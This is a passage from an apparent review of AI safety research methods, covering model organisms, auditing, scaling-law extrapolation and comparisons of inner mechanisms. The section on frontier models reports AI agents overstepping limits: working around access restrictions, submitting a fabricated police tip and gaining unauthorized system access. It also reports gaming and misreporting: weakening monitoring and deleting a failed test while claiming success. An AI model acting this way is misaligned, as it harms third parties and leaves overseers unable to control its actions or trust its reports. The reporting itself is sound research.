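|---|---|
| All seven methods together | 41.1% |
| Quirk worked into the original training data | 10.8% |
| Students of models trained on example conversations | 28.9% |
| Students of models trained on invented documents | 21.7% |
| Students of models fine-tuned on preference pairs | 6.0% |
| Students of models with the quirk in the original training data | 4.8% |

The same quirk, at about the same strength, can be fairly easy or very hard to find, depending on how the model was trained to have it. Mixing in unrelated data, which researchers had thought would make model organisms more realistic, had no consistent effect on the oracle's accuracy. Across eight comparisons, accuracy fell substantially in two, rose substantially in two and changed little in four. The ranking of the methods also differed between quirks and between base models. Reshuffling the training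 data made much less difference, so chance in training is unlikely to explain the gaps.

These results make successful audits of model organisms less reassuring. Auditors may find a hidden behaviour only because of how the researchers planted it, and a behaviour that arose naturally could be harder to detect. Szablewski and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence comes from very small models with harmless quirks, and that a taste for Italian food only loosely resembles deception.

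The training may also damage the model in general. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* reports two to three weeks of exploratory tests on three existing collections of model organisms, including models with emergent misalignment. Most did about as well as their original models on a standard knowledge test, but they got worse at following instructions, and their preferences, measured by their choices between outcomes, became much less coherent. The loss of coherence appeared in emergent-misalignment models of every size tested.

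The damage was sometimes obvious. AuditBench is a collection of models that researchers trained to hide behaviours such as flattery, partly by having them read invented documents about an AI system called PRISM-4. Arcadia Alignment collected 18,584 responses from AuditBench models based on Qwen, and 15.2% of them mentioned PRISM-4 or related names, although the prompts did not. In a sample of 300 of the responses that mentioned these names, 41% were unrelated to the prompt, which works out to about 6% of all responses. A model hiding a behaviour would be unlikely to give itself away like this, so finding the hidden behaviours in these models isn't a severe test of an audit.

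In the comments, other researchers disputed how much of this counts as damage. A member of the AuditBench team said that they had deliberately trained the Qwen models without reasoning, which probably explains why one of them so often produced broken reasoning, and that their main results come from Llama models. Another commenter found only the measure of preferences persuasive. He thought we should expect a model trained to be poetic or funny to follow precise instructions less well, and that the problem matters for tests of auditing but not for studies of emergent misalignment.

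The last point seems too generous. A model that says it wants to take over the world may have a stable preference for doing so, or it may be generally confused, and a drop in the coherence of its preferences makes confusion more likely. Emergent misalignment exists either way, but the difference affects whether we can infer from the model's statements what it would do over a long task.

*How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) proposes checking that every model organism shows the planted behaviour when, and only when, the trigger is present, keeps the original model's general abilities, and produces outputs and activations that look natural. All 11 earlier studies it reviewed had measured the behaviour itself, but most had left out several of the other checks.

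They also suggest remedies. One is to train on preference pairs instead of example answers, which kept the organisms closer to the original model. Another is to average the weights of the organism and the original:

$$W = (1 - q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{organism}}$$

Setting q = 1 gives the model organism, and setting q = 0 gives the undamaged model without the planted behaviour. Researchers look for a value in between that keeps enough of the planted behaviour and does little harm to the rest of the model's behaviour. Wang, Bau and Wallace advise against routinely mixing in chat data.

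One study retrained 80 organisms from an earlier collection on preference pairs, and both their general abilities and the naturalness of their written reasoning recovered significantly. It also re-examined 19 organisms from the *Lottery* study with the logit lens, a tool that translates activations into words, and found that the quirk showed more clearly in organisms that had stayed closer to the original model. The *Lottery* study might suggest the opposite, since more realistic training usually made quirks harder to find there. But realism refers to how the behaviour got into the model in the *Lottery* study, and to how normal the model is afterwards in the other. Nobody yet knows whether a typical organism is easier or harder to audit than a real model.

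### What frontier models have done

The evidence for some worries no longer comes only from model organisms, because developers have begun to report what their own models do. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 9 October 2026) describes four kinds of action by Claude models. The models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and bypassed limits on their own web-fetching tool. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact.

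In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was asked to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026) reports that the model landed on a police site about unsolved murders and filled in the tip form, indicating that it might have information. The site marked the message as spam, and it never reached investigators. The model's instructions matter for interpreting the case. They prohibited logging in, making purchases and several other things, but "did not rule out form submissions", according to Anthropic's report, which is quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

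Anthropic describes most of the behaviours as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. Goal misgeneralization is the closest match among the worries in this section. If a model's training mostly rewards finishing tasks and seldom rewards stopping at a barrier, then "finish the task" and "finish the task within the limits" fit the training almost equally well, just as "get the coin" and "reach the end of the level" did. The models also kept their skills, so these were not capability failures.

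The incidents resemble the toy result, but that doesn't show they have the same cause. Langosco and colleagues knew the reward exactly and could show what happened when they moved the coin in training. The incidents have other possible explanations, and an obvious one for the false tip is a gap in the instructions. Anthropic said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. If persistence then becomes rarer while everything else stays the same, that will be better evidence about its cause than the incidents are.

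The October report has less bearing on emergent misalignment. The model fabricated the tip, but it seems to have done so to complete an assigned task, and none of the four categories suggests general malice. The report is also weak evidence for or against hidden goals, which many model organisms are built to imitate, because it lists openly visible actions.

Other incidents in 2026 were more serious. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorized access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. Anthropic's test partner had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. These counts don't give a meaningful rate, because most of those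 transcripts gave the model no opportunity to gain such access.

A rate from a single test can mislead in the other direction. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines a hacking exercise that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Claude Mythos 5. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally released models.

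Ordinary use gives a better idea of how often models misbehave. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) reports an analysis of 8,600 real programming sessions by the research organisation Transluce. In the public part of the data, agents weakened monitoring or review without permission, in ways the researchers rated severe, in 1.9% of sessions, and seriously overstated their success in 1.8%. In one case, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then said the conversion was complete. In Transluce's own sessions the rates were 0.0% and 0.1%, so even in real use the rates depend heavily on who is using the models and for what. Studies of reward hacking would lead one to expect this sort of behaviour, but we can't tell from the sessions whether reward hacking in training caused it.

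Tests may also overstate how much models misbehave in use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real situations. All six did worse in the tests. Telling the agents that they were being tested made no significant difference, but correct and incorrect descriptions of the test's purpose shifted the results substantially in opposite directions. Some bad behaviour in safety tests may therefore come from agents misunderstanding the test, and researchers can't tell from a score alone whether an agent did so or is disposed to ignore restrictions.

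## Testing the result on larger models

The most direct way to find out whether a small model's failure or misbehaviour carries over to larger models is to repeat the experiment on them. Most groups can't train models near frontier size, but they can run the experiment at several smaller sizes, fit a curve to the results and extrapolate. The extrapolation's reliability depends on which curve they chose and how far they extended it.

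### An invented series

Suppose researchers test three transformers on sums of lines and waves and count an answer as wrong if it misses the true value by more than a set margin. The error rate is 40% for the model with 10 million parameters, 30% for the one with 100 million and 22% for the one with 1 billion. What would the error rate be for a model with a trillion parameters, roughly the size of a frontier model?

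One option is a straight line, where each tenfold increase in model size lowers the error by 9 percentage points. Another is a power law, where each tenfold increase multiplies the error by about 0.74. A power law can also level off at a floor, a share of cases that no model of this kind would get right. The last column of the table assumes a floor of 10%.

| Parameters | Measured error | Straight line | Power law | Power law with a 10% floor |
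|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 40% | 39.7% | 40.2% | 40.5% |
| 100 million | 30% | 30.7% | 29.8% | 29.3% |
| 1 billion | 22% | 21.7% | 22.1% | 22.2% |
| 10 billion | not tested | 12.7% | 16.4% | 17.7% |
| 1 trillion | not tested | 0% (the line falls below zero) | 9.0% | 13.1% |

All three curves pass within 0.7 percentage points of every measurement. If each error rate comes from 1,000 test prompts, chance alone would typically shift it by more than a point, so we can't tell from these data which curve is right. Yet their forecasts for a trillion parameters range from zero to 13%, entirely because of the form each curve assumes. Estimating the floor from the data doesn't help, because the curve that runs exactly through the three points has an impossible floor of −10%. Testing a fourth network with 10 billion parameters would probably show whether the straight line is wrong, but it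 would do little to show which of the two power laws is right.

The same choice matters with real models. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fits curves to the results of the five smaller models in Pythia, a public family of language models, and uses them to predict the results of the three larger ones, which have up to 12 billion parameters. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, a power law without a floor was off by 22% on average. Adding a floor cut the average error to 6%, or to 10% for a second version of the models trained on text without duplicates.

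*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains why distance makes matters worse. The usual forecast is

$$\hat{L}(C) = \hat{L}_\infty + \hat{A}\,C^{-\hat{\alpha}}$$

where C is the scale, such as the amount of computation, and the hats mark numbers estimated from small runs: the floor $\hat{L}_\infty$, the size of the part that shrinks, $\hat{A}$, and the speed at which it shrinks, $\hat{\alpha}$. If the true exponent is 0.02 lower than the estimate, the shrinking part will be about 5% larger than forecast after one tenfold step and 26% larger after five. Uncertainty about the floor comes on top of that.

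### Where small models predict large ones

Forecasts work best for pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token in text it hasn't seen. König and colleagues cite a team that accurately predicted the performance of its 67-billion-parameter model from models trained with a thousandth of the computation. The method also works outside language. In *Predict before you train* (2026), physicists fitted a curve to the losses of models of particle-collision data, then trained five more models with up to 113 times as much computation as the largest one in the fit. Each predicted loss was within 0.7% of the measured one.

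These distances are smaller when measured in parameters. If the training data grow in proportion to the model, computation grows with the square of the model's size, so a thousand times the computation means only about 32 times the parameters. By comparison, DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 170,000 times as many parameters as Garg and colleagues' toy transformer.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the relationship between model size and performance has held across a millionfold range of sizes. But researchers traced this pattern as models grew, which is much easier than predicting the performance of the largest models from that of the smallest. The report calls scaling laws "empirical regularities, not mathematical guarantees".

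Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, tested how far results from very small language models can be extrapolated. A curve fitted to models with 4 to 34 million parameters accurately predicted results for one with 268 million, about eight times the largest in the fit. When they repeated the fit on independent samples of 128 runs at each size, the curves agreed near the data but diverged further from it, mainly because their estimated floors varied greatly. A tenfold increase in size therefore seems a reasonable limit for forecasts from small models, unless specific evidence supports going further.

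Predicting which of two options will do better is a more modest goal than predicting a number. In *DataDecide* (2025), Magnusson, Tai and colleagues trained 1,050 language models on 25 datasets, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds each. For each of the 300 pairs of datasets, they checked whether the one that gave better results in small models also did so at 1 billion parameters, using ten multiple-choice tests. Results from models with 150 million parameters predicted the better dataset about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and took roughly 2% of the computation needed at 1 billion parameters. The predictions were still wrong for about 60 pairs.

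Eight ways of fitting curves across several model sizes chose datasets no better, for the same computation, than this simple ranking. That is surprising because a ranking at one size can't show that one dataset will overtake another, and the measured trends often crossed. Some of those crossings may have been noise, since the results of 1-billion-parameter models that differed only in their random seed could vary by 2 percentage points. The accuracy of the predictions also depended on the test. Small models were informative on a set of easy school science questions with a hundred-thousandth of the larger models' computation, but they were almost no help on a set of yes-or-no questions.

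Test scores are generally harder to forecast than loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the others, scores were too noisy, showed no trend, jumped suddenly, or got worse over part or all of the range. Small changes in the setup also changed the pattern. Scores on a test of common sense followed a clean trend in one study but went up and down in another, which differed in details such as the number of answer choices.

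In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue that no simple formula can cover all these patterns. They trained a neural network to forecast scores instead, and its average error on 66 tasks was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a standard S-shaped curve. But they trained the network on public records of many existing models, and a new toy task has no such records.

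### When the training data don't scale

König and colleagues note that several studies found that scaling laws hold only while the mixture of training data stays the same. *Repetition Mismatch* (Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues, 2026) shows that a forecast can fail even when the mixture stays the same, because a longer training run repeats some of the data more often.

Developers often combine a small amount of high-quality text with a much larger amount of ordinary web text, and use short runs to find the best proportions. If a run has T tokens, a share h of them comes from the high-quality set, and that set contains n tokens, the model reads the set

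$$R = \frac{T \times h}{n}$$

times. Zhou and colleagues used a set of Wikipedia articles with 117 million tokens. For a model with 1.17 billion parameters and a full run of 3.74 billion tokens, the best mixture was 15% Wikipedia and 85% web text, which means reading the articles about five times.

In a run with a sixteenth of the tokens, the best mixture was very different and contained no web text. Even a mixture of only Wikipedia repeats the articles just twice in such a short run, so using more of them does little harm. A developer who used that mixture in the full run would have repeated the articles 32 times. The predicted share of web text was off by 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1.

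The remedy is to shrink the Wikipedia set to a sixteenth of its size as well. T and n then fall together, so R stays the same for any given mixture. With this change, the error dropped to 0.10. The results were similar with medical abstracts in place of Wikipedia, and for three other models with at least 124 million parameters.

Matching repetition didn't work for the smallest model, with 30 million parameters, where the error rose from 0.25 to 0.55. That model did best when it was trained on the articles about 24 times, and a sixteenth of the set had too few different articles for it to learn from. Matching repetition was also unnecessary for researchers who could do several longer runs, although three or four of these used 44% to 94% of the tokens in a full run. Zhou and colleagues mostly trained one model per setting and did not go beyond 1.17 billion parameters.

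Each comparison used a single model size, so size did not cause the wrong forecast. Toy experiments can go wrong in the same way. If researchers train on a fixed set of functions, a longer run repeats each function more often. Raventós and colleagues found that with too few functions, this repetition moved a network towards memorizing them. Researchers who report "the effect of scale" should therefore specify what else grew along with the model.

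### When the training settings don't suit the model

*Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of a web dataset, one with duplicates removed more strictly. When used to train a model with 125 million parameters, the original version did better at one learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights), and the stricter version did better at a slightly higher one. Both rates were typical choices, so two careful teams could have drawn opposite conclusions.

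To see why this happens, consider a single training step with learning rate η. The change in the loss is approximately

$$-a\eta + b\eta^2$$

where a measures how well the data push the weights in a useful direction, and b how much the step loses by overshooting. Suppose a = 3 and b = 2 for one dataset, and a = 2 and b = 0.5 for another. With η = 0.1, the loss falls by 0.28 on the first and 0.195 on the second. With η = 1, it falls by 1 on the first and 1.5 on the second, so the ranking reverses.

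Their remedy is to train the small models with a tiny learning rate, which makes the second term negligible. The ranking of 23 datasets from a 125-million-parameter model then almost matched the ranking from a 1-billion-parameter model whose settings they had tuned separately for each dataset (rank correlation above 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match).

Lourie, Cho and colleagues found that tuning affected forecasts of loss more than anything else they tested. When they tried only 4 combinations of settings at each model size, they could see no scaling law. With 64 they could see one clearly but not estimate it precisely, and they needed 256 to estimate it accurately. Small models need the most tuning. At 4 million parameters, 8% of the combinations came close to the best result, compared with 28% at 134 million.

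If researchers use the same few training settings at every size in a toy series, the smallest networks will tend to fall furthest short of what they could do, and size will seem to help more than it does. Thorough tuning is practical for the small networks, since a single run at 1 billion parameters takes as much compute as 65,536 runs at 4 million when data grows in proportion to size.

### Abilities that appear late and trends that reverse

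Some abilities seem to be absent in models below a certain size. If so, small models provide no information about them, because every small model scores zero or at chance.

Sometimes the scoring makes steady progress look like a sudden breakthrough. If a problem has ten steps and a model gets credit only when all of them are right, a model that gets each step right 50% of the time solves 0.1% of the problems. At 80% per step it solves 11%, and at 95% it solves 60%. Magnusson and colleagues used small models' results on two programming tests to choose between datasets. With ordinary scoring, the choices were little better than chance. When they instead measured the probability a model gives to the correct answer, 80% of the choices were correct. This measure did not help on two mathematics tests, so scoring explains only some of these cases.

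A trend can also reverse in larger models. In 2022, a contest called the Inverse Scaling Prize collected tasks on which larger language models did worse than smaller ones. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that when Google researchers added PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, only four of the eleven winning tasks still showed that pattern. On six, performance fell with size and then rose, and on one it improved with size. Adding one worked example to the prompt removed the downward trend on the remaining four.

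The proposed explanation is that each task contains an easier distractor task. Suppose a question asks which of two animals is *not* a mammal. A small model picks at random and is right half the time. A medium-sized model can identify the mammal but doesn't account for the "not", so it is usually wrong. A large model does both and answers correctly. Extending the curve from the first two models would have given the wrong prediction that the largest would do worst.

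A recovery doesn't always mean the problem is solved. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) notes that on some of these tasks the largest PaLM model still did worse than the small ones. These models are several generations old, so the results don't show what current models can do, but they do show that a consistent trend over several model sizes can end.

### Whether safety methods survive a move up

Safety researchers often develop a method on small models, hoping that the improvement it brings will carry over to large ones. Recent tests of whether it does have had mixed results.

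In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a 2026 study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents invent training methods against ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and compliance with disguised harmful requests. The agents worked on models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The researchers then applied the best methods to larger models. The method against deception still worked on a model 4.5 times as large, and the other nine still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

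The tests were stricter than a simple rerun because they included a benchmark that the agents had never seen and open-ended conversations in which another AI model tried to provoke the bad behaviour. The researchers used the unseen benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so the conversations are less biased evidence. In those conversations, the trained models did better in almost every case. The increase in size was modest, though, since even 4.7 times 7 billion is only 33 billion parameters.

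An earlier attempt at a much bigger jump in model size failed. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents look for ways to train a strong model on labels from a weaker one. They scored each method from 0, for a student no better than its weak teacher, to 1, for a student as good as one trained on correct labels. On models with 0.5 and 4 billion parameters, the agents reached 0.97, while the best of four existing methods that the researchers tuned by hand reached 0.23. But when the researchers tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, the improvement was 0.5 points, within the noise.

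Anthropic's summary for a general audience describes this method as the agents' most effective. The technical report gives its score as 0.78, so the failure doesn't show that the 0.97 method would also have failed. The trial also changed the dataset and the training system along with the model, so it is hard to know what caused the failure. Wen and colleagues blame the way they extracted the large model's own judgments, which were too weak to correct the teacher's mistakes. They suspect that a better way of extracting them would help.

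They also changed the task while keeping the model the same. One of two methods that the agents had found on chat data worked on both mathematics and programming. The other worked on mathematics but failed on programming, because it relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much worse on programming. So a method can depend on a feature of the original task that nobody noticed.

Anthropic later had an AI model look for safety training for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that it closed 65% of the safety gap within 60 hours, compared with 72% for the released model. This shows that automated search can work on a frontier model, but the search targeted that model directly, so it isn't evidence that methods from small models work on larger ones.

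De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tested whether the explanation for an effect carries over along with the effect. Earlier work on model organisms had suggested that fine-tuning a model on text written by a different model can damage its abilities. They first confirmed this in a 4-billion-parameter language model. The model kept more of its accuracy on difficult science questions when trained on answers it had rewritten itself than on answers rewritten by GPT-4.1, but it also learned the intended behaviour less strongly.

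They then turned to a 32-billion-parameter model that had lost accuracy after safety training on answers written by Claude. Mixing in ordinary questions with the model's own answers restored most of the lost accuracy and kept the safety benefit. Claude's answers to the same questions did not help, as expected if the source of the text is what matters. This control makes the result more convincing than similar scores at two model sizes would. The researchers concede that their results may not be very surprising, and they tested only fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning.

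Another of their experiments shows that an effect can carry over from one model to another even if its explanation doesn't. Earlier work on Claude had found that training a model on the reasons for a behaviour makes the behaviour spread to new situations. De la Fuente and Conmy taught a small model to put its answers to mathematics questions in a box. It boxed only 10% of its answers to other questions, but 95% if the training answers began with a sentence stating the rule. This is consistent with the earlier finding, but a neutral sentence that didn't mention boxes also raised the figure, to 63%, and they don't know why.

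### Should a good idea work on handwritten digits?

Researchers can also test an idea on smaller models. MNIST is a set of small images of handwritten digits that a network can learn to classify within seconds. In *Omniscaling to MNIST*, the safety researcher Alex Cloud recommends acting as if every good idea in machine learning should work on MNIST. He argues that future AI may differ greatly from today's language models, so a method that works only because of a quirk of those models may not last. MNIST experiments also take so little compute that researchers can discard bad ideas quickly.

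He gives an example from his work on subliminal learning, in which a language model picked up another model's preference for an animal from number sequences the other model had written. To check that the effect wasn't specific to language models, his team tried a version with digit classifiers, and the effect appeared there too. An effect that appears in two such different systems is unlikely to depend on the details of either.

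Cloud says the assumption behind his advice is false. Language models work well because they exploit the structure of language, which images of digits don't have, so a good method may need to exploit that structure too. Some properties that matter most for safety, such as the ability to do AI research, exist only in large systems. He also stresses that success on MNIST is never sufficient.

A commenter on the post agreed with starting small but thought MNIST was too easy. Logistic regression, one of the simplest statistical methods, can solve it, so networks trained on it often do nothing interesting. Researchers would therefore reject good ideas that need a slightly harder problem and keep ideas that work only on very easy ones. Cloud may have rejected a good idea this way in 2022 when, by his own account, he decided against research into reverse-engineering neural networks because a small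 digit classifier might contain no understandable algorithm. A transformer that has to work out an unknown function from examples needs some procedure for doing so, even if the classifier has no such algorithm. A failure on MNIST is weak evidence against an idea unless there is reason to think the idea should work on something so simple.

### What a convincing series contains

A series doesn't have to reach frontier size to be useful. At a minimum, it should have these features:

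1. At least four sizes for the fit, each several times larger than the last. A power law with a floor has three unknown numbers, so three sizes can't test it.
2. Separate tuning at every size, and several random seeds, so that a reader can compare the trend with the noise.
3. A list of everything that grew along with the model, including how often the training data repeated.
4. A graded measure next to any pass-or-fail score.
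5. A prediction for one larger model, with the formula chosen before anyone trains it. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), the researchers leave out all runs of one size, refit their curve and measure how far it misses. They treat the miss at their largest size, 680 million parameters, as the least error to expect beyond it.
6. A forecast that stops about one factor of ten in size beyond the largest tested model, or a reason to go further.
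7. A second task that shares the supposed cause but little else, and preferably a second kind of training.

By this standard, the 2023 study of lines and waves still needs a series of tests across model sizes, because its size comparisons left out the sums of lines and waves. A follow-up could train networks from 1 million to 1 billion parameters on separate lines and waves, measure the average error over thousands of sums, and predict the result for a network with 10 billion. To test a change of task, it could teach language models two writing rules in separate documents and then ask for a text that follows both. If the error on the sums shrank with size while the language models kept failing to combine the rules, even a smooth trend on the toy task would be a poor guide to performance on the language task.

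## Checking whether small and large models work the same way inside

Tests on larger models show only that an effect persists up to the largest size tested. Researchers have better reason to expect it beyond that size if the same cause produces it in both the small model and the large one, because they can then ask whether future models will share that cause. But finding the cause in the large model requires studying that model directly, which makes it unclear what purpose the small model served.

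### The extrapolator's circle

Philosophers of science call this problem the extrapolator's circle. *Extrapolation of causal effects* (Khosrowi, 2019) gives a simple version. Researchers know that in one population X causes Z, which causes Y, and they want to know whether X also causes Y in a second. Because populations differ, they should check that the mechanism is the same in the second. But if they establish there that X causes Z and Z causes Y, they have their answer without needing the evidence from the first population.

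In his 2008 book *Across the Boundaries*, the philosopher Daniel Steel replies that researchers need to compare only the stages of the mechanism at which the two systems are most likely to differ. *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Trott's review of the book, recounts Steel's main example, which concerns aflatoxins, poisons produced by mould. Aflatoxins cause cancer in rats, but researchers found no such effect in mice. People exposed to aflatoxins had more liver cancer, but many of them also had hepatitis B, which causes liver cancer too. Researchers couldn't ethically feed people aflatoxins to find out whether the poisons cause cancer in humans.

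Researchers compared how mice, rats and humans metabolize the poison. The first phase was similar in all three. In the second phase, mice detoxified the poison very effectively, while rats and humans did not. Human cells in the laboratory also developed the same kind of mutation as cells in living rats. These findings made the rat a better guide to humans than the mouse, although nobody had traced the full path from exposure to cancer in a person.

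Steel adds a shortcut for cases where the whole effect has to pass through one late stage. Researchers can check whether the cause changes that stage in the target. If it does, any differences at earlier stages weren't large enough to block the effect.

The reply works for aflatoxins. It supports the claim that a cause matters in the target, but it gives little evidence of how much the cause matters. It also depends on researchers knowing where differences are likely, which toxicologists had learned by comparing several species.

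Khosrowi also objects that policymakers usually want to predict the effect of something that hasn't happened yet, whereas the question in the aflatoxin case was what had caused cancer in people who had already been exposed. Suppose free bed nets reduced malaria in one region, and a government wants to distribute them in another where nobody has any. The effect depends on whether people hang the nets over their beds or use them for fishing, and the government can't learn this from existing statistics in the second region because people there don't have nets yet. Khosrowi suggests studying parts of the mechanism separately, for instance by testing the insecticide on local mosquitoes and asking people how they would use the nets.

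When a large model's weights are public, researchers can compare its inner workings with those of a small model. They can read the activations at any stage, change them and rerun the model as often as they like. The small model suggests what to look for among the large model's billions of numbers. If the large model's weights are secret, only its developer can make the comparison. Nobody can make it for a model that doesn't exist yet, so claims about future frontier models are predictions.

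### Modular addition

Modular addition works like adding hours on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 7 is 4 because the count starts again after 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on a version with 113 positions instead of 12 and worked out how the networks got their answers.

1. The network represents each input number as an angle. It stores the cosine and sine of ωa and ωb, where ω is a frequency that sets how far around the circle each unit goes.
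2. It combines these values into the cosine and sine of the summed angle, using the identities

$$\cos(\omega(a+b)) = \cos(\omega a)\cos(\omega b) - \sin(\omega a)\sin(\omega b)$$

$$\sin(\omega(a+b)) = \sin(\omega a)\cos(\omega b) + \cos(\omega a)\sin(\omega b)$$

3. It gives every possible answer c a score of cos(ω(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the right answer.

On the 12-hour clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 becomes 270 degrees and 7 becomes 210. The first identity gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × (−0.5) = −0.5, and the second gives 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 120 degrees, which is 4 o'clock. The sum passes 12, but this needs no extra step because a full turn brings an angle back to where it started.

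With 113 positions, one frequency isn't enough. If each unit is 1/113 of a turn, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.998, so they are hard to tell apart. If each unit is 40/113 of a turn, the neighbours score −0.61. The networks add the scores from several frequencies, and only the right answer scores highly on all of them. Nanda and colleagues confirmed this account by analysing the weights and activations, and by deleting the signal at chosen frequencies and checking the effect on the answers.

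Two years later, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for a similar method in three language models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. They found one, with some differences:

| | One-layer transformer | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Addition on a clock with 113 positions | Ordinary addition |
| Inputs | Points on circles | Points on a helix, which combines circles with a straight line |
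| Combination | The identities above | Middle layers turn the helices for a and b into one for a + b, by a calculation not yet isolated |
| Answer | A score for every candidate | Later layers read the answer from the helix for a + b |

The straight line makes sense because ordinary sums keep growing and don't wrap around. Kantamneni and Tegmark also altered the models' activations and found that the helix for a + b affects the answer. That helix is the sort of late stage that Steel recommends checking, so there is good evidence that these language models add using circular representations, as the small network does.

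The evidence is weaker for the combination stage, where differences are plausible. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work in which changing the training settings led small networks to learn qualitatively different mechanisms for the same modular addition, but it argues that a single, more abstract algorithm underlies them. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks Trained on Modular Addition* (2025) found the trigonometric method in a recurrent network, which reads its input one item at a time and has no attention. Whether two networks "work the same way" therefore depends partly on how detailed the claim is. There is good support for the claim that language models represent numbers on circles, but predicting exactly which sums they get wrong would require understanding the combination stage.

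Nanda and colleagues also used the mechanism to explain grokking, in which a network first fits its training data and only much later becomes accurate on new cases. Accuracy jumped suddenly, but the trigonometric method had been growing steadily beforehand, and the jump came while the network was removing what it had memorized. An internal measure could have revealed the new ability before it showed up in tests. Developers would like such a warning for dangerous abilities in frontier models, but they would first have to identify the mechanism to measure.

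### In-context learning as gradient descent

For modular addition, researchers disagree mostly about details. For in-context learning, they disagree about whether language models use the proposed mechanism at all.

Garg and colleagues' transformer learned some procedure for working out a linear function from examples. That procedure could be gradient descent. The transformer would run it on a small linear model held in its activations while processing the prompt, without changing its own weights.

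An attention layer can do this exactly. Suppose the examples are pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, the linear model starts with all its coefficients at zero, and the loss is half the total squared error. After one step of gradient descent with learning rate η, the model's prediction for a new input x is

$$\eta\sum_i y_i\,(x_i\cdot x)$$

Attention also computes a weighted sum over earlier positions. If the weights are $x_i \cdot x$ and the information passed along is $\eta y_i$, the two sums are identical. For the examples (1, 3) and (2, 6), a new input of 4 and a learning rate of 0.1, both give 0.1 × (3 × 4 + 6 × 8) = 6. The right answer is 12. A second step of gradient descent gets closer, giving 9, and a transformer with more layers could carry out more steps.

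*Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (von Oswald et al., 2022) describes this construction and reports experiments that trained small attention-only transformers on linear regression. The trained networks behaved very much like gradient descent, and in the simplest cases their weights matched the construction. The result interests safety researchers because a transformer that learns to run gradient descent is a "mesa-optimizer", a learned system that itself runs an optimization process. Some arguments about AI risk concern mesa-optimizers whose objective differs from what their developers intended. The objective in these experiments is only to fit the examples in the prompt, which is very different from having aims in the world.

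The construction leaves out softmax, the step in standard attention that makes the attention weights positive and scales them to add up to 1. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) pointed out other differences in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* The small transformers were trained on the in-context task itself, whereas language models pick up in-context learning as a by-product of predicting text. The construction's parameters also have properties that those of real language models lack.

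They then compared the two processes in LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta, by giving it examples in its prompt in one condition and fine-tuning it on the examples by gradient descent in the other. The sum above doesn't depend on the order of the examples, but order affected in-context learning and gradient descent differently. The two processes also changed the model's output probabilities in different ways, and the gap varied with the dataset and the number of examples. Shen and colleagues concluded that the equivalence is still an open hypothesis.

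Other researchers had reported similarities between in-context learning and gradient descent in language models. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) found that untrained models, which can't learn from their prompts, got similarity scores comparable to those of trained models. The scores were therefore poor evidence of a shared mechanism. The paper also pointed out that in ordinary gradient descent, the update to an early layer depends on what the later layers do, whereas information in a prompt flows only from earlier layers to later ones. A variant of gradient descent with the same restriction resembled in-context learning more closely.

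*Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) has since extended the theory to softmax attention and to classification, where it arrives at a modified form of gradient descent. This removes one of the known differences between the construction and a real transformer, but not the difference in training, so it can't show that a model trained on text learns the same procedure. Anyone who applies a result about gradient descent to a chatbot's in-context learning is still assuming, without confirmation, that the two work the same way.

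### Subliminal learning

For subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher's trait from unrelated data, researchers have a theorem as well as experiments.

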